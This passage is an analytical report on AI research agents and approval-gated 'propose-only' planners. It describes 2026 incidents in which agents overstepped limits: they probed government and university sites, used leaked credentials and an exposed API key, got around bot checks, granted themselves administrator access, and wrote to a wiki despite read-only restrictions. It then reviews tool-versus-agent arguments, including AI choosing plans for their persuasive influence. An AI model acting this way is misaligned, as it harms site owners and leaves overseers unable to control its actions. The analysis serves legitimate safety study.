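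More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests that the agents came from OpenAI. Of those requests, 99.6% fit the question about counselors, so it is fairly clear what the agents were doing. OpenAI was still investigating in late September. Cable and colleagues are less sure about a similar case in Canada, where agents sent 899 requests to the national archives while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of those requests were attempted attacks, all of which apparently failed.

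In the Census Bureau case, an agent found login details that a developer had left exposed online and used them to retrieve Census data. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have used them, and described the data as neither classified nor sensitive. Outlook India adds that the data was public anyway, so only the way the agent got it was improper. This may be the same incident as the question about county earnings, but that isn't confirmed. The scale is also unclear.

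**Medicare.** The most serious of these five cases happened in Australia on 18 June. While OpenAI was training a model to research medicines on the public web, the model got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. Australian officials stressed that the portal contains no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised.

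There is little doubt about who was responsible, since both the Australian government and OpenAI have acknowledged the incident. On 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the company's chief strategy officer later apologized at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and accepted that OpenAI should have told the government sooner.

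Some of these break-in attempts were over trivial questions. Agents sent seven probes to a digital library at the University of New Mexico because they couldn't retrieve a photograph, and sent a dozen more to a site that publishes US education data. None of the attempts Cable and colleagues found on the scanner appears to have succeeded, though they note that public records are incomplete.

A human researcher might also reload a page many times, and some would try a password they found online. But most people would at least notice when they went from one to the other. The agents' records suggest a more gradual slide, in which the next attempt was just whatever hadn't failed yet. (Whether any of this broke the law is a separate question, which comes up with the definitions of the action boundary.)

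### Other companies' agents

Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, but it has also been searching its records and publishing some of what it finds. Agents from companies that disclose less may do the same things unnoticed.

TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* describes a fleet of agents running on servers of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, they made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. A typical question was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Amap's bot defences blocked ordinary requests, so the agents tried to get around them, mostly without success.

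The agents succeeded with one method, using an Amap key they found in another company's public source code to get real data about places. The researchers who traced the activity couldn't tell whose account paid for those requests. The requests had a small but real external effect, which would have occurred even if everything the agents learned about the zoo was public. Tencent acknowledged the behaviour as unintended. It said that the agents were evaluating third-party models, not its own, and that it was tightening its controls on network access.

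A volunteer report listed on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page adds weaker evidence about three other developers. In October, the volunteers described versions of the MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past registration and bot checks while taking public tests, but did not establish that any attempt worked. This report and the Tencent case make it less likely that something specific to OpenAI's training causes the problem.

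### One harmful request, or many harmless ones

An agent that uses someone else's key or opens a non-public file can do damage with a single request, so limiting the number of calls would hardly help in those cases. Other harm comes only from volume, as when the clinic planner fetched a price page 4,000 times.

The UN scans averaged about 235 a day, or one every six minutes, a negligible load for almost any site. The 200,000 requests to the Education Department averaged 2.3 per second if the agents spread them over the whole day. The question needed only about eight numbers, two for each state, so presumably many agents or many runs were working on it at once.

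A standard model of queues shows when such a load starts to matter. If requests arrive at random and a server can handle m per second on average, the average time to get a reply when λ arrive per second is

1 / (m − λ)

Suppose a small site can handle 10 requests per second, and its usual visitors send 6 and wait a quarter of a second on average. If a group of agents adds 2.3 requests per second, the wait rises to about 0.6 seconds, which few visitors would notice. If a second group takes up a similar question at the same time and adds as many, 10.6 requests arrive per second, and the queue grows until the site starts to fail. Neither group would have caused this alone, and neither can see the other. The Education Department's site evidently had far more capacity than this.

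OpenAI's own systems provide a clearer case of harm from volume. In its timeline of the events before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reports that sustained high-volume agent activity made an internal store of software packages unavailable on 4 July. The company also found that agents had given themselves administrator access, and it had rebuilt the store by 8 July. The agents were not doing web research, and the service belonged to their own developer, but if agents can overload a service at a major AI company, they could probably overload a county library's website too.

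The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Popular pages are cheap to deliver because Wikimedia keeps copies of them close to its readers. Requests for rarely read pages have to go to one of its main data centres, and bots request far more of those pages than people do. Bandwidth used to download images and video had also grown by 50% since January 2024.

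Wikimedia blamed this growth mainly on programs that collect training data for AI models, so its figures don't measure the load from research agents, and they are now well over a year old. But research agents probably also request pages that are expensive to deliver, such as when someone sends one to find an obscure statistic.

The agents' requests burdened third-party services as well as the site with the data. Agents sent many of their requests to the Education Department through a public web archive, which had to process each one and store the results. They used the threat scanner in a similar way. Both services exist for other purposes.

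### What OpenAI's review has found so far

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing what its agents had done on the internet during training and evaluation. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to early October reports from TechSpot (*OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026) and Reuters (*OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). The records total about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and Mint reports that the company expects the review to take months.

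Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, puts the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day, so three months would cost at least $45 million. The agents' requests cost almost nothing by comparison. A company that ran a propose-only planner without keeping good records might never work out what the planner had touched.

OpenAI says that the more than 100 notices do not imply as many security incidents, since a notice may only concern a design issue or weakness that an organisation might want to fix. This seems fair, and the SEC case shows that even an acknowledged incident can involve little harm.

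Some later findings have been more serious. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public historical data on bushfires. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. In mid-October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. California has since sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that 80 incidents show a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

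OpenAI replies that most of the activity it has reviewed was routine, with agents reading public web pages to answer questions and often choosing government sites because they are authoritative. This is very plausible, since an agent looking up a county's population will usually find it on the first try and have no reason to do anything strange.

But "most" could mean 60% or 99.999%, and the difference matters at this scale. If one research task in 100,000 escalates, a company that runs a million tasks a day will have ten such cases daily. The published incidents don't show how often this happens either. OpenAI warned, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that they shouldn't be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs. The true rate could be lower or higher than the headlines suggest.

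OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is reviewing cases in order of severity. If it can recognise severe cases in advance, the records it has not yet examined should be milder, and the overall picture should improve as the review continues. The two critical incidents that surfaced in October are some evidence against this, although they may have been near the front of the queue all along.

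"Routine" can also describe either the task or what the agent did to complete it. The Medicare and Education Department cases both began with routine tasks, researching medicines and looking up school statistics, so a reviewer who sorted the records by task would have put them with the harmless ones.

Nearly all of these cases come from training and testing, where developers may give agents unusual permissions or questions chosen to be difficult. A finished product may escalate much less, because its developer has trained it further and added safeguards. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention since it restored limited internal access to its long-running model with new monitoring. But collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* explains that the agents on the German wiki were also supposed to read the web without writing to it, and that restriction failed.

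Estimating how often research escalates would require a random sample of complete records, including the many runs in which nothing happened. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on traces that agents left on public services, which miss agents that used private routes. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations, including Transluce, access to some of its internal systems. This access can include training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, and might make such an estimate possible.

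## Does approving the final plan make the process safe?

When OpenAI's model reached non-public Medicare files, there was no finished answer for anyone to reject. An approval gate comes at the end of the research, so it seems unlikely to protect anyone from the research itself. Written out, this worry has five premises:

1. A good plan needs facts that the planner doesn't have.
2. To get them, the planner must choose among possible information-gathering calls.
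3. It chooses calls for what they contribute to the plan.
4. Some of those calls have external effects.
5. The approver judges the plan after the calls have happened, usually without seeing their effects.

If all five are true, rejecting a plan can't prevent what its research has already done. The problem is mostly timing. Even if the manager in the clinic example could see every effect of the research, including the broker's phone calls, the manager could do nothing about them before the next morning. Seeing the effects would help the manager repair the damage and write better rules for next time.

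People have debated most of these premises since at least 2011, usually by asking whether an AI much smarter than any person would be safe if it only gave advice.

### Karnofsky's tool and its fixed data

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. Holden Karnofsky was helping run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and he was criticising a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his terms, an agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a data set, and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but then explains the result to the user. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it.

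Karnofsky had already responded to the objection that a tool might do something dangerous while collecting data. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. It could perhaps also have a short list of safe actions for collecting more data, such as using Google's API. If it needed anything else, it would tell people what to collect and why. Over time, people could stop reviewing particular steps that had proved to work as intended.

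The argument doesn't apply to a planner whose data is really fixed, because such a planner makes no calls. Karnofsky's rule for further data also requires human review before each new kind of research, which is stricter than approving only the finished plan. So he was not defending the design most planners on sale now use.

His example of a safe action looks weaker today, since a series of searches can reveal a confidential purchase. Gradually relaxing review has a similar problem. A reviewer who asks whether a credit check "works" will probably look at whether it returned accurate figures. A hundred checks could pass that test even though each one left a mark on another company's file.

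Even Google Maps doesn't use fixed data. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users' phones constantly send Google Maps their locations and traffic conditions. Drivers who follow its directions also change the traffic, so its advice causes some of what it measures next.

### How much a planner gains by choosing its own questions

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that a system with fixed data will usually do worse than one that chooses what to learn. Suppose the planner wants to know the lowest price the clinic owners would accept, to within 1% of the range it considers possible, but can find out only whether they would accept a particular price. If the prices are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 100 answers. If it chooses each price to halve the remaining range, seven answers are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. In general, choosing the prices this way reduces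 the number of answers needed for an error of ε from being proportional to 1/ε to being proportional to log(1/ε).

This supports the first two premises and also shows why they lead to trouble. The buyer can read a hundred old answers in a file without revealing anything new to the owners, but asking seven new questions, each halving the remaining range, would make it fairly obvious to them what the buyer is trying to find out.

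Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does, because the agent can always choose to just answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also covers only the score the agent is working for, so it leaves out the 40 brokers' time.

Much of Gwern's evidence concerns choices that stay inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a hard problem. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, in games that nobody outside would have noticed. This evidence is a good reason to let a planner choose what to compute, but a much weaker reason to let it email strangers. The planner needs to make external calls only when it lacks a fact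 that is outside the machine, such as whether the owners will sell.

Gwern also objects to tools because human checks slow them down. If those checks take up half the time of a job, even an infinitely fast planner can only halve the total. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the reviews that Karnofsky wanted during research and keep only the one at the end.

### A search that plans itself

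The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of the third premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage Gwern quotes at length. Bostrom imagines software sophisticated enough to plan its search for a solution to some problem before starting it. That plan may specify which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. The software might then stumble on an "unorthodox idea", such as starting by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. In Bostrom's scenario, the catastrophe happens when the software carries out this plan.

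A propose-only design requires approval for only one of the planner's two plans. By the time the manager receives the plan for buying clinics, the planner has already written and carried out its plan for researching them. Some products show a research outline in advance, but even these outlines don't list the actual calls.

The 2026 cases were all far less serious than Bostrom's catastrophe, but they have the same structure, because agents trying to get ordinary statistics took steps that their developers had not approved.

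Does a program need goals to plan a search? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky was criticising, had argued that it does. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the critique, quotes him as writing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think and to "plan its acquisition of knowledge". Karnofsky found this vague. He replied that it didn't deal with the analogy to modern software, which seems to optimize well enough while running as a tool. (Not all software waits for approval, however. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without consulting the driver.)

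The argument about approval holds whichever of them is right. A program that wants nothing could still rank the possible calls by expected usefulness and send the top one. If that call is a credit check, it leaves a mark that the bank sees. Karnofsky's point that a tool has no wants is a reason to expect it not to deceive its user, but it doesn't protect the clinic chain from the effects of the tool's calls.

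An earlier exchange came closer to how planners now work. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, the programmer Jaan Tallinn insisted that the process of calculating an answer must itself be safe. Karnofsky responded with a two-line program that makes a prediction from its data and prints it. Tallinn replied that someone would only have to connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best packets of data to send to the internet. Karnofsky doubted that people would do this with Google Maps, because hooking it up to drive a car was neither easy nor tempting.

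The tool-call cycle is roughly this kind of loop, with ordinary software as the master program. The goal in Tallinn's imaginary version was to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, whereas this one looks up clinic prices. AI companies evidently found the loop tempting, and it turned a program that only produces text into one that contacts other people's computers.

Tallinn also proposed a test for anyone designing an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The designer should say what the oracle would do with a hard question, and what mechanism guarantees that working on the question has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable test for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. In 2026, it would be fair to ask the same about a planner that can't find a photograph in a university library.

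### What the approver can judge

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) questions how much an approver sees. He points out that a dangerous plan from a very capable AI would be a list of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and wouldn't say "kill all humans". The approver has to rely on the AI's own summary of where those steps lead, so the safety of the design depends on how the AI decides what makes a good summary.

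The clinic plan has a more ordinary version of this problem. It might include the line "a broker indicates that the owners are open to offers", which is true and useful, but omit that the broker learned of the purchase from the planner's question. A complete log of the calls would help, but reading 300 entries at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, and the log lists the calls without their consequences. For example, the manager can't tell from "Credit check completed" who else can see the check.

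Approvers also make mistakes about the plan itself. Gwern reports that people who rate language models' answers are easily fooled by fluent but wrong text, and expects users to check less as they trust a system more.

Armstrong granted that approval stops some bad plans. His example is a plan to kill people one at a time, starting with Abdul and Beatrice. An agent could start killing without approval, but if a tool proposed the plan, even in disguise, people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. Approval helps against any plan that people can recognise as bad before it's too late, which includes most bad business plans.

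### Three claims with different evidence

Arguments against propose-only AI often mix three separate claims: that research has side effects, that a planner might choose a call because of its side effects, and that the finished plan influences the person who reads it.

There is strong evidence that research has side effects. It includes the leaked prompts in Search Console, the pages Web Accelerator deleted by following their delete links, and the thousands of posts on the German wiki. The argument about approval depends only on this claim, and it would hold even for a planner whose only goal was to find the right answer.

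Training could teach a planner to choose calls for their side effects. Gwern lists, among Bostrom's worries about oracles, that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that a rival buyer for the clinics will appear, and a grader will later check the planner's forecast of whether one does. Reading old news might make the forecast right 60% of the time. Emailing 40 brokers might make a rival 90% likely to appear, so the planner could predict one and be right 90% of the time. Training the planner on its forecast accuracy would favour sending the emails.

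There is less evidence that this happens. The OpenAI model that needed a web page to cite uploaded its own file to the internet, and the agents using the wiki posted answers there for one another. In both cases, they chose calls because of the changes those calls would make, but they didn't alter the facts under investigation. Each case is also a single episode, so the two provide little evidence of how common such choices are.

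Any useful plan influences its reader, but it is disputed whether the AI selects plans for their influence. Armstrong thought a tool AI might. If it counts only plans that achieve the goal, and people can stop a plan halfway, it will favour plans that people never want to stop. Armstrong (2014) adds in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan will often use the AI itself, since it is among the most capable resources the user has. For example, a clinic plan might reasonably recommend that the AI keep watching prices and talking to brokers. A manager who approved that plan would be approving future calls that nobody had described.

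Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* puts the same worry in terms of how an AI scores its output. If developers merely restrict an agent to text, the text becomes its means of acting, and it will write whatever it expects to have the best results, treating the reader as part of the environment. Such an AI ranks a plan π by its expected utility U given that it outputs the plan:

E[U | do(π)]

Arbital contrasts this with a "planning oracle", which assumes that people will carry the plan out:

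E[U | do(π), people obey the plan]

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the hospital group carries it out, but has a 20% chance of approval. Plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. Under the first rule, A scores 2 and B scores 5.4, so the AI proposes B, and it could raise either score by making the plan more persuasive. Under the second rule, A scores 10 and B scores 6, so the AI proposes A, and making either plan more persuasive would not raise its score.

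A developer could try the same approach on research, by having the planner score each call as if it changed nothing except the planner's information. The planner would then have no reason to write to brokers to create a rival buyer, but it would also have no reason to avoid accidental effects, including some that its user would want to avoid. In the earlier bid example, a planner using this rule would value the question to the broker at 3 even when the resulting price rise cut its real value to 2.2.

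Recommendation systems provide some evidence that selecting for influence works. Gwern cites a 2019 talk about a YouTube system whose developers trained it to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The speaker called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users towards "a different state". The developers wanted the system to influence users, so it isn't evidence that a planner would learn to influence people without its developers intending it.

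Claims about much more capable systems rest mainly on argument. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that "just talks". It argues that such an AI would have to predict people's reactions in detail to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and that it could use the same abilities for other purposes. This seems right about an AI that persuasive, but a hospital doesn't need one to compare clinics.

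### Prediction without goals

If goals are the problem, one response is to build a system without any. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty, so answers are given as probabilities. One intended use is to help human scientists with their research.

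A system like this could also help design experiments without carrying them out, by estimating how much each possible observation would reduce its uncertainty. This reduction is usually measured as information gain, in bits. In the clinic example, suppose the probability that the owners will sell is 0.4. Emailing a broker who is right 80% of the time has an expected gain of about 0.27 bits, while searching old news that gives the right answer 70% of the time has an expected gain of about 0.11 bits. The email ranks first because the measure ignores what the broker learns from it.

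So Scientist AI, if it works, answers two of the three claims. It should have no motive to choose an observation for its side effects, or a wording for its influence on the reader. Research would still have side effects. If the system only ranks possible observations and a person decides which to make, that person can consider the side effects beforehand and notice, for example, that the top-ranked observation means emailing a gossip. If a developer adds a loop that automatically makes the top-ranked observation, with no person checking it first, the result is close to Tallinn's master program.

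Arbital raises a different, hypothetical problem for designs that only estimate probabilities. A system that never chooses anything for its consequences may be unable to choose what to think about next. It might then never become capable enough to matter, or might lose to rival systems that do choose their thoughts for their consequences. This failure might be avoidable, because a system could choose its next computation by a rule that refers only to the computation, as a chess program does when it decides which moves to examine first.

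### Objections

A planner may not need to evaluate its effects on the world, but failing to evaluate an effect is a common way of causing it by accident. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argues that a tool just correctly reports which plans would score highly, without trying to bring about a high score. If so, the fear of manipulation is misplaced. This is a good reply to the claim that planners choose calls for their side effects, but not to the claim that research has side effects.

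A system may also not stay indifferent to its effects. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and developers can't prevent this just by wishing for a docile tool. The behavior of the agents that kept trying to get past restrictions in 2026 is consistent with this. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that Karnofsky had in mind a more transparent program, whose reasoning people could inspect. Language models are much less transparent, so inspecting one is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it considers its effects.

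When the planner only runs ordinary searches, approving the final plan deals with most of the risk to the user, because the searches' effects are usually trivial. That stops being true once the planner writes to people. In rough numbers, suppose one plan in ten is bad, a bad plan causes the hospital group a loss of 5 units, and the manager catches 80% of the bad ones. Approval then prevents an average loss of 0.4 per plan. In the earlier illustration of query leakage, about one research task in 600 led to a reaction. If a reaction causes a loss of 2, the expected loss from searching is about 0.003 per plan, less than a hundredth of what approval prevents. But if the planner also emails a broker who has a one in three chance of telling the owners, the expected loss is 0.67, more than approval prevents. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the user.

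Human consultants also affect the world when they gather information. A consultant hired to look at the clinics would search the web, order a credit report and probably call a broker. If the manager would otherwise have hired a consultant, comparing the planner with no research at all is too strict. Compared with the consultant, the planner may have only small extra effects, and one that reads more and phones less could even have fewer effects.

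But clients usually control consultants by agreeing at the start on whom they may contact and what must stay confidential, rather than by approving the final report. A consultant who talks carelessly can lose the client or face a lawsuit. Consultants also work slowly enough that somebody is likely to notice a mistake before they have repeated it 200,000 times. The comparison therefore supports giving planners similar instructions, with some means of enforcing them, before the research starts.

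The argument doesn't apply to a planner with no live access. One of Armstrong's readers proposed an AI that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, then returns to its initial state after each problem. It would have no calls to choose among and would know nothing about the people reading its proofs. Another reader answered that its usefulness depends on what people give it. It could help engineers if they gave it some physics, but it might become dangerous again if it were given enough knowledge of people. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly objects to AIs that only produce proofs, on the grounds that nobody has found a theorem that would keep the next AI from doing harm.

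That is a high bar for a hospital group that only wants to know whether to buy some clinics. No theorem can prove whether the owners would sell, but a planner could work out the financing, the staffing and the likely number of patients from stored documents and a copy of the hospital's own figures. Its plan would still influence the manager, and it would have to leave the owners' answer blank. The manager could then decide whether the rest of the plan is good enough to justify calling the broker.

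## Where information gathering becomes action: six definitions tested

A manager who tells a planner to research freely but ask before acting needs to know which calls count as acting. Engineers, lawyers and AI researchers have used at least six definitions. A call is an action:

1. under the label test, if the developer has labeled its tool as one that writes;
2. under the change test, if it changes the state of anything outside the planner;
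3. under the observer test, if an outsider could tell from what they observe that the planner made the call, or what the call contained;
4. under the purpose test, if its external effect is part of the reason the planner chose it;
5. under the permission test, if it goes beyond what the user or the owner of the source has allowed;
6. under the size test, if its expected effect passes a set threshold of size or irreversibility.

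The table applies the six definitions to the eight calls in the clinic example. Its entries are based on three assumptions: an outsider is anyone outside the hospital group, all the group's planners share one store of notes, and the data vendor has labeled its credit check read-only.

| Call | Label | Change | Observer | Purpose | Permission | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the chain's debts | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
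| 2. Fetch the chain's website | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Run a credit check | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| 4. Read the hospital's database | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Save a note on the price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends |
| 6. Email a broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Ask the manager about staff | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Fetch a page 4,000 times | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |

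Every call counts as an action under at least one test, but none counts under all six. The email counts under five, the most of any call. It counts under the permission test only because the purchase is confidential and the manager never said the planner could contact anyone. How many tests the credit check counts under depends on the vendor's terms and on whether other lenders can see the check. For the 4,000 fetches, the number depends on the site's rules and on how much traffic the site can handle.

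### Labels and changes of state

The label test is the easiest to automate because software can apply it before a call without any information about the world. But a label, such as "safe" for web methods, doesn't guarantee what the call will do, so the credit check passes the test even if it leaves a mark that the chain's bank will see.

The change test has the opposite problem, since under it the planner would need permission for almost everything it does. Nearly every live request makes a computer write a log entry, and even a question to the manager changes what the manager is thinking about.

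Exempting trivial changes such as log entries would not fix the definition, because the size of a change to a computer is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The log entry for the debt search is as small as any other, but it would let someone at the search company work out who is interested in the chain.

Applying the test also requires deciding what is part of the planner. The table lists the saved note as an external change because other managers' planners can read it, although the note would be internal under the CoALA framework.

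### What an outsider can observe

The observer test comes from computer security. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer wanted a precise way to state that one group of users on a shared computer reveals nothing to another group. Their condition, noninterference, compares two runs of the computer. Let w be the full sequence of commands that everyone gives, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. The first group doesn't interfere with the second if, for every w and every user u in the second group,

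what u sees after w = what u sees after purge(w)

For a planner, the deleted commands are its calls, and u is any outsider. A call is an action if deleting it would change anything an outsider sees. This test resembles the comparison of two histories used to state the propose-only promise, but it leaves out changes that no outsider can observe.

Deleting a call tests only whether outsiders can tell that the planner made it. To test whether they can tell what it contained, we can replace the call with another of the same kind and check whether outsiders see any difference. Cryptographic schemes for private retrieval pass this second test but fail the first, since the server still knows that someone sent a query.

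The answer depends on who counts as an outsider. The table lists the saved note as invisible because everyone who might read it works for the hospital group. If the second manager counts as an outsider, the note becomes an action because it affects that manager's budget. Likewise, the database read becomes an action if the administrator who checks the access log counts as an outsider. Choosing the observer is useful because the group can name the people it wants to keep from finding out, such as the chain's owners and rival buyers.

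Strict noninterference is too demanding for the open web. If a planner's requests slow down a small site, other visitors wait longer for their pages, which violates the condition even if none of them knows why. Goguen and Meseguer also defined it for computers whose output is fully determined by their input, whereas an outsider on the web sees the planner's requests mixed with thousands of others.

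A looser version measures how much an outsider learns. Suppose an analyst at the search company thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular organisation plans to buy the chain. The planner then makes a search that a buyer is three times as likely to make as anyone else. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, which hardly matters. Five independent searches of this kind would raise the odds to 243:99, or 71%, even though a check on each search alone would have passed all five.

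Even this version measures only what outsiders learn, so a planner that deleted the hospital's own records would pass as long as nobody outside noticed.

### Effects that explain the choice

Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues formalized the purpose test in *Agent Incentives* (2021) using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show a decision, the things it affects and the score the decision-maker is trying to raise, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

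A simple diagram of the broker email has four nodes. One arrow runs from the planner's choice to the broker's reply, and another from the reply to the planner's score. A third runs from the choice to a rumour among the chain's nurses. No arrow leaves the rumour, because nothing about the nurses affects the score.

A planner has an instrumental control incentive over something if its expected score would change when that thing alone responded as though the planner had chosen differently. Suppose the planner sends the email but the nurses behave as though it hadn't. The broker's reply and the score stay the same, so the planner has no such incentive over the rumour, which is therefore an accident.

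In the earlier example, by contrast, a planner has to forecast whether a rival buyer will appear. It emails 40 brokers, which makes a rival 90% likely, and forecasts that one will appear. If rivals behaved as though the planner had sent no emails, the same forecast would be right only 50% of the time instead of 90%. The emails therefore improve the forecast's accuracy by making a rival more likely. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits an incentive of this kind to influence something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

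The result depends on how much detail the diagram includes. The broker can't reply without reading the email, so a finer diagram would have an arrow from the planner's choice to what the broker knows, and another from there to the reply. The planner then has an incentive to change what the broker knows, and the email counts as an action. By the same reasoning, so does every search, because the search engine has to receive the query before it can answer. The "No" entries in the table depend on leaving out of the diagram whatever the recipient needs in order to answer. Philosophers who distinguish intended harms from merely foreseen ones have had similar trouble saying where the intended part stops.

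The purpose test is far too weak to define action for a propose-only promise. It depends on the planner's reasons, which make no difference to the nurses. It also allows every accident in the earlier sections, including Web Accelerator's deletion of pages.

A planner's reasons do help predict what it will do next. If it starts a rumour by accident, giving it an equally good source that doesn't gossip should solve the problem. A planner that benefits from the effect has a reason to find another way to cause it if the first is blocked. The OpenAI model that uploaded its own file so that it could cite a web page had such a reason, because it needed the page to exist.

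A diagram shows what a planner that perfectly optimized its score would have reason to do, but a real language model may have learned something else. A developer could check by running a simulation in which brokers answer the planner's questions but never talk to anyone else. The planner should send fewer emails than before if it was using them to start gossip, and about as many if it was using them only to get answers.

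### What the user and the source allow

The permission test involves at least two people, who may disagree. A manager may want the planner to read a competitor's prices even though the competitor's terms forbid automated visits. US computer-crime law is a useful guide to the source owner's side, because courts have had to decide when reading data on someone else's computer is wrong.

The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, and thereby obtaining information, even if nothing on the computer changes. Someone who sues under this part of the law must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, so a civil claim requires a small minimum loss as well as a lack of permission.

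In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court heard the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or folders. It compared this to asking whether gates are up or down, and left open whether a written policy can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. So if the clinic planner is allowed to use the patient database for planning and uses it to look up a broker's medical history, it has gone far beyond what the hospital allows but may not have broken this law.

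In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ collected profiles that LinkedIn members had made public, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found in a preliminary ruling that the CFAA likely doesn't cover pages open to everyone. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

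An agent that works inside a customer's account raises a new question about whose access it is using. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks its AI assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon, which had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, sued in November 2025, and a district judge granted a temporary ban in March 2026.

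On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the decision depended on who accessed the computers, not on whether access was open or closed. This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

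Smith's ruling covers only the meaning of "access" on the evidence then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. Smith also distinguished a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to take part. In that case, the court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook.

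This matters for planners because many research services, unlike Comet, send their searches and page requests from the AI company's own servers, so the fact that decided Perplexity's appeal is absent in their case. A company whose planner reads public pages can cite hiQ. If its planner signs in to a site with a customer's password after the site has objected, Power Ventures looks like the closer precedent.

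The dispute has since moved partly to contract law. The August ruling expressly left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit let the ruling stand on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, just after blocking Meta's assistant Muse from its store, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract, not hacking law. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.
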